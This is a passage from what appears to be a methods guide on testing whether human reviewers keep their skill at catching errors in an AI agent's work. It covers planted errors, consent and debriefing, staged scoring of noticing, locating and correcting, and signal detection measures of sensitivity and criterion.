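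Researchers have deliberately used this kind of influence to improve detection in visual search. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10 percent of the displays. Adding 50 displays with known answers, each followed by feedback, helped the students find more of the rare Ts in the ordinary displays, while false alarms stayed very rare. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues had earlier found a similar benefit from short bursts of frequent targets, but false alarms also rose.

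The benefit did not spread to other targets. In the second experiment by Becker and colleagues, students looked for both Ts and Os. When all the added displays contained the same letter, students got better at finding that letter but not the other. In a third experiment, eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often in the added displays but did not examine more shapes overall, which may explain the result.

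At the payment company, a reviewer who keeps finding planted errors in reference numbers may start every review by looking there. Her score on those errors will rise, but she may still overlook a wrong currency conversion. Results from a regular programme of planted errors can therefore show excellent detection of the kinds of error it includes while detection of other kinds stays the same or gets worse. To check for this, the researcher can leave some kinds of error out of the regular programme and plant them only in occasional tests.

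### What to tell reviewers

If the company tells reviewers nothing about the planted errors, they will probably work as usual, at least at first. But they will estimate the error rate from what they find. A skilled reviewer who catches five errors on the first morning will expect more, while a colleague who misses all five will conclude that the agent is doing well and read faster. The gap between their scores may then exaggerate the difference in their skill. Reviewers also can't consent to a test they don't know about, and secrecy is hard to maintain over several years because one reviewer who recognises a planted error will tell the others.

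The company could instead tell reviewers that it will sometimes plant errors, without saying when or how many. This allows reviewers to consent, and the warning applies equally to every case because it is always in force. Reviewers may be more careful because they know someone is measuring them. Becker and colleagues cite an experiment in which filming people as they searched improved their detection overall, but they still missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare. If this extra care fades as the novelty wears off, scores will fall from the first test to the second even though nobody has lost skill. An unscored trial period before the first test would give the novelty time to wear off.

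The third option is to tell reviewers the error rate. This gives them all the same expectation, which makes it attractive for a formal test away from daily work. But if the company announces that exactly 20 of 100 changes are flawed, reviewers can keep count and adjust their answers to match. Someone who has objected to 20 changes by the eightieth case may approve the rest, and someone who has objected to only 12 may start inventing problems. The researcher can reduce this by giving each case a separate 20 percent chance of being flawed and telling reviewers that the total could be higher or lower than 20.

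A score at an announced error rate of 20 percent also doesn't estimate what reviewers catch at work, where they expect errors to be rare. People's beliefs about the rate can change their behaviour even when the rate stays the same. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment in which falsely telling people that they had missed targets made them detect more of the rare ones. A company shouldn't mislead its reviewers about their own mistakes, but it can easily mislead them by accident through the feedback it gives.

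Reviewers who get feedback after every case learn how rare errors are, because most of the feedback confirms that they were right to accept. In the pooled results, such feedback was associated with greater reluctance to report rare targets. Giving feedback only on planted errors makes errors seem common instead. The simplest approach for a test of skill is to give no feedback until reviewers have finished the last case.

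Even identical instructions can't fully equalise expectations between test dates. Suppose the agent made serious mistakes in 10 percent of its changes in the first year and in 1 percent by the third. By the third-year test, reviewers will be used to finding almost nothing wrong, and may approve flawed changes they would have questioned before, even if their skill is unchanged. Becker and colleagues began each condition with 40 or 50 practice displays that contained targets at the rate used in the test, so that people could adjust. A company could do the same with a smaller set of unscored cases, state the same rate at every test date, and ask reviewers beforehand how often they think the agent makes a serious mistake. If their estimates have fallen along with their hit rate, changed expectations may explain the lower hit rate.

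The stakes should also stay the same between tests. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets better when rewards differed between targets than when they were equal. A bonus for catching double charges, introduced between two tests, could affect the scores as much as any change in the reviewers.

### Planting errors in live work

A formal test with 20 errors at a 2 percent error rate takes 250 hours of a reviewer's time, almost all of it spent on the 980 clean changes. If the company instead plants the errors in her ordinary work, she would have reviewed the clean changes anyway, so the test adds only the five hours she spends on the planted ones.

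Airport security already does this with a system called threat image projection, which inserts a fictional threat, such as a gun or an explosive, into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. When the screener reports the threat, she immediately learns that it was fictional. According to Becker and colleagues, many countries require such a system, which both trains screeners and monitors each one's performance. In the United States, a screener whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training.

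The system continuously records which known threats each person catches during ordinary work, which is the data a study of skill loss needs most. A company with such a record for its code reviewers could see whether detection had been falling for months, rather than relying on a single afternoon's performance.

But the record covers only the threats in the image collection. Screeners may learn to recognise the pictures if the collection is small, and they may spot a badly blended picture as a fake. The hit rate also measures only how screeners perform with the system switched on. A screener who sees a fictional explosive every few days expects explosives more than she would if she saw only real ones, so the system may be improving the performance it measures. That is good for passengers, but it makes the hit rate a poor guide to how well she would do without the system.

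False alarms are harder to count. A bag without a fictional threat may still contain a real one, so if a screener objects to it, someone has to open it to find out whether she was right. Similarly, when the payment reviewer objects to a code change that the researcher didn't alter, she may have found a real fault. To estimate her false-alarm rate, the company would need experts to examine a random sample of unaltered changes, including both those she approved and those she rejected.

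Planted errors also add to the real ones. If 3 percent of the agent's changes already contain a serious mistake, planting errors in another 2 percent raises the rate reviewers see to about 5 percent, so the company would be measuring detection in noticeably worse work than usual. Evans and colleagues avoided this by spreading their 100 cases over nine months. At a slower pace, though, the agent may change during the test. A reviewer who checks 25 changes a week needs 40 weeks to check 1,000, and the agent may have had several updates by then.

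The company could divide the work among ten reviewers, each with 100 changes and two planted errors. It would have its 20 results in four weeks, but they would measure the team as a whole. Two errors per person are too few for a manager to judge any one reviewer. To track individuals, the company would still need a formal test with a higher rate of planted errors.

Planted errors may be worth using to improve detection as well as to measure it, but there are alternatives. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening, in which two people check each case. A company that wants to catch more errors but doesn't need to measure its reviewers might do as well to have two people check each change.

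### Consent, removal and debriefing

A planted error in a payment program can charge real customers twice if the reviewer approves it and the company's systems process the approval as usual. The safest arrangement copies the airport system, where a fictional gun can't hurt anyone because it exists only on the screen. The reviewer sees the flawed version in her review tool, but the company's code store holds only the verified original. If she approves the flawed version, the software discards it automatically.

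A planted error can still cause harm after its approval is blocked. The reviewer might copy the moved line into another program, or tell a new colleague that this is how the company handles retries. If she recognises the danger, she might raise an alarm and have the payment service shut down. Someone who isn't taking the test therefore needs a list of the planted errors and has to be reachable whenever reviewers are working. Some errors should never go into live work. A false test result in a patient's record could mislead another doctor within minutes, so a hospital should use recorded cases in a separate session.

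Reviewers can consent to planted errors without knowing when they will appear. The company can ask for their agreement for the coming year and tell them what kinds of work will be included, who will see their scores and what will happen if they do badly. They should be able to refuse without penalty, although an employee may find it hard to believe that her employer won't hold a refusal against her. It helps if an outside researcher holds the individual scores and gives the company only group results. This also protects the measurement, because a reviewer who thinks she could lose her job over a low hit rate has every reason to object to anything doubtful. Her colleagues will then spend their time answering the objections.

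Debriefing has to correct any false belief the test created. A reviewer who approved the moved line may now think that a new reference number for each attempt is safe. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, a physician who remembered the flawed advice as sound could later apply it to a patient. The reviewer needs to know what was wrong, why it mattered and that the flawed version never went into use.

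Debriefing the reviewer immediately would be kindest, but it would also put her on guard for the next case. A reasonable compromise is to wait until the end of a short test round, perhaps a week, and to tell her at once if she starts to act on the error. To reuse a case in later years, the researcher can explain the rule about reference numbers with a different example, without discussing the original case.

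## Scoring noticing, locating and correcting separately

The researcher needs to score separately whether a reviewer notices an error, locates it and corrects it. Suppose three reviewers in the payment company's test object to the moved line. One writes only "I'm not happy with these retries". Another marks the line and explains how it could charge a customer twice. The third sends back a working program. If the researcher records only that all three objected, she won't be able to tell a year later whether reviewers have stopped noticing errors, can no longer locate them, or have forgotten how to correct them.

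| Outcome | What the reviewer has to do | Answer that earns credit for the moved line |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Flag the change, with or without a reason | "I'm not happy with these retries" |
| Locating | Mark the passage and explain what is wrong with it | "This line makes a new reference number for every attempt, so the bank won't recognise a repeat" |
| Correcting | Supply a version that removes the fault and adds no new one | A program that creates one number before the first attempt and reuses it for every retry |

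Research on AI models uses similar divisions. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a model replies to a planted error in three ways, by saying only that the answer is wrong, by pointing to the problem, and by supplying the fix. *MedErrBench* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests separately whether models can detect an error in a clinical note, locate it, and correct it.

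Two raters can agree on whether a reviewer noticed, located and corrected an error only if they don't have to guess what she was thinking. The noticing score therefore depends only on her recorded decision, and the raters judge only her stated reason and her repair. So a reviewer who objects only to a variable name gets credit for noticing but not for locating.

### Succeeding at one stage and failing at another

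A reviewer with a vague doubt may never find the fault herself, but her doubt is still useful because she can hold the change back and ask a colleague. In *MEDEC*, Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues (2024) asked two doctors to check clinical notes, some of which contained one planted error. On notes from real hospitals, the doctors judged whether a note contained an error with 76 and 77 percent accuracy. When they also had to pick out the faulty sentence, one was right on 42 percent of the notes and the other on 71 percent. Both sets of figures include notes without errors, where the correct answer was that nothing was wrong.

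The way these errors were built may explain part of the gap. Each one had to contradict at least two other parts of the note, so a doctor could notice the contradiction but pick the wrong part of the note as the error. Two doctors are too few to show how common this is, but a study that recorded only their flags would have scored them equally.

A reviewer can also find the fault and repair it badly. Suppose she moves the line that creates the reference number too far up, so that the program creates one number when it starts and uses it for every customer. She understood the danger of double charges, but the bank now treats every later customer's purchase as a repeat of the first and ignores it, so the company isn't paid for those purchases.

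Finally, a reviewer can remove an error without noticing it. If she finds the agent's retry code long-winded and replaces it with the company's standard retry function, which handles reference numbers properly, the fault disappears, but she has not shown that she can detect it. The researcher should record such cases separately as accidental removals, which count towards the quality of the final program but not towards the reviewer's checking skill.

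### What edits to AI drafts reveal

Accidental removals are a particular problem when researchers infer detection from edits. In *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare*, Biro and Ratwani describe an experiment they published with colleagues in 2025. They gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that the physician could edit before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one misspelled the name of a medicine, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one attributed a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, to a stomach bug.

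The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* examined whether physicians' edits had eliminated each error before the message went out. For each of the four errors, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to address it adequately. Fifteen missed the ketoacidosis. Only one physician dealt with all four.

For each flawed draft, seven to nine of the physicians (35 to 45 percent) sent it unedited. By subtraction, another four to eight edited it but left the error in.

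An unedited draft is fairly good evidence that the physician didn't notice the error, at least when the error is dangerous. A physician might notice a misspelled medicine but leave it because the patient will understand. Drafts that physicians edited without fixing the error are harder to interpret. Some physicians may have sensed a problem and changed the wrong sentence, while others were only making the message more personal. In one example from *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, a physician kept the first paragraph of an AI draft and added details about the patient to the second.

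The successful edits are ambiguous too. AI drafts are generally longer than the replies clinicians write themselves, according to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, so physicians have reason to shorten them. A physician who cut the vaccination paragraph for length would have removed the outdated advice without knowing it was outdated. The review found that studies commonly measure message length and edit distance, which is how much the text changed. Neither measure shows whether a physician noticed the error, because a physician can rewrite most of a message and leave the error in, or remove the error by changing one word.

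To find out what the physicians noticed, a researcher could return to the drafts after the last message and ask what, if anything, was wrong with each one. Asking after every message would put the physicians on guard for the next. Even with the questions left to the end, some physicians might recognise an error only because they were asked to look again, so the researcher should keep these answers separate from the original edits.

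The physicians took the test only once, so the results aren't evidence of lost skill. The results also don't show how much the AI drafts hurt performance, since all 20 physicians saw them.

### Credit for naming the real fault

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) call a rejection that names the actual error a "right-reason hit". They tested five AI models as overseers of another AI's recommendations. In one task, the user wanted an affordable French restaurant in Nashville with good food and service. The flawed recommendation was too expensive, so an overseer earned a right-reason hit only by rejecting it and citing the budget.

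The overseers rejected nearly all the flawed recommendations, and 98.1 percent of those rejections named the criterion that the recommendation violated. Most were therefore not the product of general suspicion, even though the overseers also rejected many sound recommendations. Identifying the problem was easier than in most reviewing because each flawed recommendation broke exactly one of the user's stated criteria and the evidence was always in view. No people did the task, so the figure doesn't estimate how often human reviewers object for the right reason.

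People can object to a flawed note for the wrong reason. One note that Ben Abacha's team used describes a woman with heartburn, fatigue and pale skin. Her doctor orders a test for blood in the stool in the flawed version, instead of referring her for an endoscopy, an examination with a camera. Of the two doctors who checked the note, one accepted it as correct and the other objected that the patient had not had proper follow-up after a cervical biopsy. If the score depends only on whether a checker flags the note, that objection counts as a hit, although the doctor had not found the planted error.

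Raters need an answer key to apply the right-reason rule. It should be written before the test and list what an adequate reason must contain. For the moved line, the reviewer must say either that the reference number changes between attempts or that the bank won't recognise a repeat. "Retries are dangerous" isn't enough, because it is equally true of the sound version.

The scoring key shouldn't require reviewers to name the class of error, because someone who describes an error correctly but misnames its class has still found it. Clinicians who reviewed the English test cases in *MedErrBench* found that 7.5 percent had the wrong label, mostly because the labellers had confused "management" with "treatment".

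### Scoring location in radiology

Radiologists have long dealt with the problem of right answers given for the wrong reason. A reader may call a mammogram suspicious because of a harmless spot and miss a tumour elsewhere in the image. Lewis, Wells and colleagues (2026) therefore report two measures in *Comparing Radiologists’ and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms*. Case sensitivity is the share of cancer cases that the reader rates as suspicious. Location sensitivity is the share of cancers for which the reader also places a mark within the radius of the true lesion.

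Some studies combine location with the reader's confidence. In a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) analysis, readers rate how likely it is that each image contains a lesion. The researcher plots the share of lesions they catch against the share of healthy images they wrongly call abnormal, at each level of confidence. *Application of Ideal Observer for Thresholded Data in Search Task* describes the localisation version (LROC) for searches where the lesion could be anywhere. In LROC, a catch counts only if the reader also finds the right place.

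"The right place" needs a tolerance. *Examining the Influence of Digital Phantom Models in Virtual Imaging Trials* reports an experiment with simulated lesions 3 millimetres wide, in which a mark counted if it fell within 2 millimetres of the centre. That is the lesion's own radius plus half a millimetre for an unsteady hand. In *Low-contrast lesion detection in neck CT*, readers drew an outline instead, and the researchers compared it with the true region using the Dice coefficient:

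Dice = 2 × area in both regions / (area of the reader's region + area of the true region)

A value of 0.5 or more counted as correct. The same score can be applied to code by counting lines instead of area. A reviewer who marks six lines that include all of a four-line fault scores 2 × 4 / (6 + 4) = 0.8 and passes, while one who marks 40 lines around the same fault scores 0.18 and fails. The threshold prevents reviewers from earning credit by marking large parts of the program.

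The rule works badly for very short faults. A reviewer who marks the moved line and the three lines after it scores only 0.4, even if her explanation is perfect. A fault in a program can also have more than one reasonable location, such as the line that creates the number or the line that sends it to the bank. The answer key should list every acceptable location, and a correct reason should outweigh a mark that is off by a line. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025) found that AI models checking clinical notes often identified the right type of error but assigned it to an adjacent sentence, whereas physicians rarely did. Raters therefore probably won't have to decide many such cases when the reviewers are human.

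When one piece of work contains several errors, researchers can borrow free-response methods, which let readers make as many marks as they like. *Extracolonic Findings* describes a plot of the share of lesions found against the average number of false marks per case. A code reviewer who finds every planted error but attaches nine baseless complaints to each change would score well on the share of errors found and very badly on false marks.

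These methods don't cover omissions, because a tumour is always somewhere in the image. The AI's reply about the sick child, for example, didn't mention ketoacidosis, so there was no sentence for a physician to mark. Raters can credit a reviewer with locating an omission if she names what is missing, wherever she puts her comment.

### Judging the repair

Checking a repair takes more than running the test that exposed the fault. In *Where Is the Bug and How Is It Fixed?* (Böhme, Soremekun and colleagues, 2017), 12 programmers, nearly all of them professional software engineers, worked without AI on 27 real bugs in two widely used programs. For each bug, they received a report and a failing test, and had to point out the faulty code, explain the fault and write a patch.

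On average, 10 of the 12 participants gave essentially the same diagnosis. Their patches were much less reliable. Of the 290 they submitted, 97 percent passed the test participants had been given, but the researchers reviewed the patches and found only 63 percent correct. Of the 108 incorrect patches, 60 broke something that had worked before, 22 fixed the fault only partly, 19 hid the symptom, and 7 used an unacceptable workaround.

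Since the participants knew from the start that each program had a bug, the experiment didn't test noticing. It shows that skilled people who can explain a fault may still repair it wrongly, and that a passing test can hide the mistake. For the payment change, the researcher needs a simulated bank that receives the first request and loses the reply, another test with two different customers, and an expert to read the code.

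Comparing a repair with the original program isn't enough to score it. For 18 of the 27 bugs, at least one participant found a correct fix that worked on a different principle from the official one. Automatic scores based on text similarity have the same weakness in medicine. For one note in *MEDEC*, the reference answer was Bruton agammaglobulinemia. One doctor wrote X-linked agammaglobulinemia, another name for the same disease, but a program that compares words would score that answer lower.

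Raters should also record how much harm a wrong correction would do. A repair that leaves the double charge in place is no worse than approving the agent's version, but the program that gives every customer the same reference number would do more damage. Raters can therefore grade each repair as correct, partly correct, no improvement, or worse than before. Only correct repairs count in the scoring chain, but a rise in harmful ones also matters.

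### Time and agreement between raters

Slow checking can cancel out the time that AI saves. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that physicians may spend more time editing AI-drafted replies than they would need to write their own. A time limit can also distort the scores. If a reviewer has fifteen minutes for the whole task and now takes twelve to notice the fault instead of six, she has only three left for the repair. Her correction score may fall even though she can repair code as well as before.

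A separate time limit for each stage avoids this. The review software should record when the reviewer flags the change, marks the passage and submits the repair. Böhme and colleagues relied on participants' own estimates, which averaged 32 minutes for diagnosis and 16 for the patch. Some participants found it hard to tell where one activity ended and the other began.

At least two raters should score each reason and repair independently, without knowing who wrote it or in which year. If they scored each year's answers in that year, they might become stricter between the two rounds, which would make reviewers seem to have got worse. The researcher can prevent this by keeping the first year's answers and having the raters score both years' answers together, in shuffled order.

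Simple percentage agreement makes raters look more consistent than they are, because two people who pass almost everything will agree often by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two raters each pass 80 of 100 repairs and agree on 90. They would agree on 68 percent by chance alone (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

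Chen and colleagues used kappa to measure how consistently raters sorted the reasons their AI overseers gave for rejecting sound recommendations. Two people labelled 103 of these reasons without knowing which model had written them, and their kappa was 0.87. Two AI judges had a kappa of 0.89 with each other on the full set, but only 0.71 to 0.76 with the people. A company could use AI judges to score many answers, but it would have to compare a sample with human ratings, because two AI judges can agree with each other while making the same mistakes.

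Raters also need a way to settle disagreements. In Biro's (2025) study of AI-written clinic notes, two reviewers categorised each error independently, then discussed their differences until they agreed. The researcher should calculate kappa before any such discussion, because the procedure requires the raters to agree by the end of it.

### The scoring chain

If a correction counts only when the reviewer has located the fault, and a location counts only when she has flagged the change, the three outcomes form a chain:

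share corrected = share noticed × share of those located × share of those corrected

If 15 code reviewers each judge 20 planted errors, and another 20 of equal difficulty a year later, each round gives 300 judgements.

| | At the start | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed | 210 (70.0% of all) | 174 (58.0% of all) |
| Located | 179 (85.2% of those noticed) | 139 (79.9% of those noticed) |
| Corrected | 152 (84.9% of those located) | 104 (74.8% of those located) |
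| Corrected, as a share of all 300 | 50.7% | 34.7% |

The reviewers correct 48 fewer errors than before. To find out why, the researcher can change one rate at a time. If only noticing had declined, they would have corrected 126 errors (174 × 0.852 × 0.849), which is 26 fewer than at the start. The lower rate of locating accounts for another 8 lost corrections, and the lower rate of correcting for another 14. The split depends somewhat on the order of the calculation, but noticing accounts for the largest share either way. If the researcher works backwards from the last stage, noticing accounts for 22 of the lost corrections, locating for 8 and correcting for 18.

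The parts of the decline may have different causes. Reviewers may notice less because they trust the agent more or expect fewer errors. Deference is a poor explanation for the failed repairs, because reviewers who reach that stage have already rejected the agent's work and explained why it is wrong. They may have lost the skill to repair it, be short of time, or be putting in less effort. The fall in locating is small enough to be chance even if the 300 judgements are treated as independent, which overstates the evidence because each reviewer made 20 of them.

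### Conditional and overall rates

In the table, the percentages for locating cover only the errors that people noticed, and the percentages for correcting cover only the errors that they located. These conditional rates can change when the mix of errors reaching a stage changes, even if nobody has become better or worse at that stage.

Suppose a test contains 100 easy errors and 100 hard ones, and the reviewers locate everything they notice.

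| | Noticed | Corrected | Corrected, of those noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy errors, both years | 90 | 81 | 90% |
| Hard errors, first year | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| Hard errors, second year | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| All errors, first year | 140 | 106 | 76% |
| All errors, second year | 110 | 91 | 83% |

The reviewers repair each kind of error exactly as well as before once they notice it, but they no longer notice many of the hard ones. The conditional rate of correction counts only noticed errors, so it rises from 76 to 83 percent because fewer hard errors pull the average down. Of all 200 errors, the reviewers now correct 45.5 percent, down from 53.

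The mix of people can change too. If the best programmers on the team become overconfident and start approving changes after a glance, their weaker colleagues will make a larger share of the remaining repairs. The conditional rate of correction will then fall even though no one has become worse at repairing code. This could explain some of the decline from 84.9 to 74.8 percent in the larger example.

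Overall rates, which divide by every planted error, don't have this problem. In the larger example, the share of all errors that reviewers located fell from 59.7 to 46.3 percent, and the share they corrected fell from 50.7 to 34.7 percent. But an overall correction rate doesn't show whether a reviewer located an error and failed to correct it, or never located it. A study should report the number of errors at each stage along with both kinds of rate, and break these results down by error class and reviewer where there is enough data.

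Reporting both still doesn't show how well reviewers would have repaired the errors they missed. To find out, the researcher can give help after the last case. She tells each reviewer which of their approved changes were flawed and asks them to find the fault in each. If a reviewer can't find it, she shows them the line and asks for a repair. Every reviewer then attempts to repair every error, much as programmers did in the experiment by Böhme and colleagues, where they started from a bug report. The researcher should score these answers separately, because help makes the task easier, and should use only errors that she doesn't plan to plant again.

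## Separating the ability to detect errors from the readiness to object

A reviewer's hit rate depends on both her ability to tell flawed work from sound work and her readiness to object. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to perception, separates the two. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes using it to study people who oversee AI.

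### How suspicion becomes an objection

Each code change the payment reviewer reads raises some level of suspicion. Clean changes usually leave her only slightly suspicious, though an unfamiliar layout can make sound code look dubious. Flawed changes make her more suspicious on average, but some look harmless. A graph of how often each level of suspicion occurs would show two overlapping bell curves, with the curve for flawed changes further to the right than the one for clean changes. She objects when her suspicion passes a cut-off. Her hit rate is the share of the flawed curve beyond the cut-off, and her false-alarm rate is the share of the clean curve beyond it.

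If she raises the cut-off, she catches fewer errors but also has fewer false alarms, and lowering it does the opposite. She can catch more errors with fewer false alarms only if the curves overlap less. Learning how banks treat reference numbers would reduce the overlap, because the moved line would then alarm her while sound retry code would not. Forgetting it would increase the overlap again.

Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. A d′ of 0 means she can't tell flawed changes from clean ones. The criterion (c) is the distance from the midpoint between the centres to her cut-off. She leans towards accepting changes if c is positive and towards objecting if it is negative.

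Langer and colleagues also count unfair outputs as errors, so the researcher must choose a standard of fairness before scoring reviewers. Suppose an AI system refuses more refunds in one district than in another because more requests from the first district arrive late. A reviewer who objects scores a hit if the standard is equal refusal rates, but a false alarm if the standard is equal treatment of equally late requests.

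A company needs to know whether sensitivity or the criterion has changed, because the remedies differ. Quality inspectors in factories often find fewer faulty items as their shift goes on. According to *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999), this usually happens because their readiness to object changes, and the remedies for that would fail if the inspectors had become less able to see the faults. The payment company could make the opposite mistake by sending its reviewers on a course about bank transfers when they only needed encouragement to speak up.

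### Calculating d′ and c

Both measures come from the hit rate and the false-alarm rate:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z takes a percentage and gives the point on a bell curve below which that percentage of the curve lies, measured in standard deviations from the average. Half the curve lies below the average, so z(50%) is 0. Eighty percent lies below a point 0.84 standard deviations above the average, so z(80%) is 0.84, and by symmetry z(20%) is −0.84. In Excel, the function is NORMSINV.

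Suppose a reviewer starts with a hit rate of 80 percent and a false-alarm rate of 20 percent. The table shows two results she might get a few years later.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 20% | 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68 | 0 |
| Later, result A | 66% | 10% | 0.41 + 1.28 = 1.69 | 0.43 |
| Later, result B | 66% | 20% | 0.41 + 0.84 = 1.25 | 0.21 |

In both later results, she misses about a third of the errors, up from a fifth, so the hit rate alone can't distinguish the two results. In result A, she objects less often to both flawed and clean changes but can still tell them apart just as well as before. In result B, she objects to clean changes as often as before but catches fewer errors, so her sensitivity has fallen.

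Her c also rises in result B, although her unchanged false-alarm rate shows that her cut-off has not moved relative to clean changes. The flawed changes now look less suspicious to her, which lowers the midpoint between the curves and leaves the same cut-off further above it. When d′ has fallen, the researcher should therefore check the false-alarm rate before concluding from c that a reviewer has become more cautious about objecting.

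The percentage of correct decisions doesn't solve the problem. If 20 of 100 changes are flawed, the reviewer judges 80 percent of all 100 correctly at the start, 85 percent in result A and 77 percent in result B. A company that looked only at accuracy would think result A was an improvement, although the reviewer now lets through more double charges. Result A is similar to what Caruso and colleagues found when targets became rare. People demanded more evidence, but their sensitivity didn't change reliably.

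To check whether sensitivity has fallen, the researcher can use a task that involves no cut-off. The reviewer sees two changes, one flawed and one clean, and says which is flawed. If the reviewer doesn't favour the first or the second, a d′ of 1.68 corresponds to about 88 percent correct choices, and a d′ of 1.25 to about 81 percent. The two changes have to be different pieces of work, because comparing two versions of the same program would reveal the moved line. The task doesn't measure how readily the reviewer would object on the job, so it supplements the ordinary test.

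### Similar accuracy with a different criterion

An experiment with word puzzles shows how comparing accuracy can hide a change in people's decisions. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 people in Britain sets of 16 words and asked whether each set contained a particular theme. One group worked without AI. Three groups saw a yes-or-no recommendation prepared with GPT-4, either alone, with explanations, or with tools for exploring alternatives. A fifth group could explore the evidence but saw no recommendation. The AI outputs were right 70 percent of the time. Each person judged ten sets with feedback and then ten without.

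Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups. But the criterion was 0.19 to 0.34 lower in the three groups with recommendations than in the group without AI, so people in those three groups needed less evidence before saying that a theme was present. The group that explored the evidence without a recommendation did not differ significantly in criterion from the group without AI.

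A hit in this experiment meant finding a theme in a puzzle, and participants never had to decide whether an AI's work was flawed, so these results don't mean that AI recommendations make reviewers quicker to object. In code review, someone who needs less evidence to say yes may approve more, which would appear as a higher criterion for objecting. The lack of a significant difference in d′ also doesn't prove that sensitivity was equal, especially with so few puzzles per person.

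Benk and Miller report that people who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their criterion did not differ, and they conclude that experts are as susceptible to the shift as novices. But their participants were lay people recruited online, so the conclusion needs testing with professionals. The finding still suggests that a company shouldn't assume its senior engineers are immune.

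### What the checker adds to the person

The score from aided checking combines the reviewers' ability with the checker's. To separate them, the researcher can test the same people with and without the checker and score the checker alone on the same cases. In Gan and Gan's model, the squares of d′ add up:

aided d′² = unaided d′² + checker's own d′²

The model uses squares of d′ because random errors partly cancel when evidence comes from independent sources. Averaging four independent thermometer readings halves the random error. Similarly, combining four equally good, independent sources of evidence doubles d′ and quadruples its square.

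In Gan and Gan's illustration, the organisation detects 50.0 percent of errors without the middle checker and 91.1 percent with it, at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent in both cases. Its d′ is therefore 1.645 without the checker and 2.993 with it. The squares of these values are 2.71 and 8.96, so the checker adds 6.25, which matches the square of its d′ of 2.5 when scored alone. Subtracting one d′ from the other would give only 1.35 and make the checker look much weaker than it is. Of the 2.71 without the checker, people with no training in this kind of error would account for 0.25, and the remaining 2.46 measures trained skill.

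The two figures for the checker match because the model assumes that people use all of the checker's evidence and that none of it duplicates their own. The checker may add less for real reviewers than its own score would suggest. If the reviewers in the illustration ignored their own judgement and copied the checker, their aided d′ would be 2.5. They would catch about 80 percent of errors instead of 91, and the checker would appear to add only 3.54. The shortfall of 2.71 is all that the reviewers could have contributed themselves.

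A shortfall can occur without any deference if the reviewers and the checker rely on overlapping evidence. If both look only for a missing reference number, both will pass the moved line, and combining their judgments adds little. Elvers and Elrif (1997), in *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays*, had people watch for abnormal states together with an automatic alarm. Their combined sensitivity fell as the person's information and the alarm's became more dependent on each other.

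Researchers can tell deference from shared blind spots by comparing reviewers' scores with and without the checker on planted errors that the checker misses. Reviewers who defer catch fewer of these errors when the checker has cleared the code, while reviewers who share the checker's blind spots catch few of them in either condition.

People can also fall short by ignoring good advice. In *Leaving money on the table*, 127 people did a detection task with and without an automated aid. Their aided performance fell furthest below the best possible when the aid was most reliable, because they didn't rely on it enough. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, found a similar reluctance in ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgements, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. When the AI disagreed with people, they adopted its answer 34 percent of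 the time if it was right and 20 percent of the time if it was wrong.

Berger and colleagues adapt the approach of Langer and colleagues but count following correct advice as a hit and following wrong advice as a false alarm. With that coding, the average hit and false-alarm rates give a d′ of only about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63. A positive c here means reluctance to take advice, whereas in a test of error detection it means reluctance to object, so readers comparing studies have to check what each one counts as a hit.

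The payment company can detect this reluctance by measuring how often reviewers approve changes that its checker has correctly flagged as errors. If they do so often, they are underusing the checker. Part of a shortfall may also come from the checker's output, because a plain pass or fail gives reviewers less information than a graded score, and the equation holds only for a graded score. If the aided score is higher than the equation predicts, the reviewers and the checker may be making each other more effective, for instance because the checker's warnings are useful only to someone who understands payments.

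Researchers should measure the AI's accuracy again at every test date, because people's accuracy with its help can fall when the AI gets worse. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 48 physicians and final-year medical students classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The AI's accuracy was 90 percent in the first of four blocks, then 60, 50 and zero percent. The participants' accuracy with its help fell from 81 percent in the first block to 58 percent in the last. Half of them gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, and the accuracy of those first answers did not change significantly, so their ability to classify the sounds had held up while the AI's advice increasingly misled them. Before the researchers asked directly about changes, only six of the 48 participants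 had reported noticing that the AI had become less reliable.

### Missing clean cases and perfect scores

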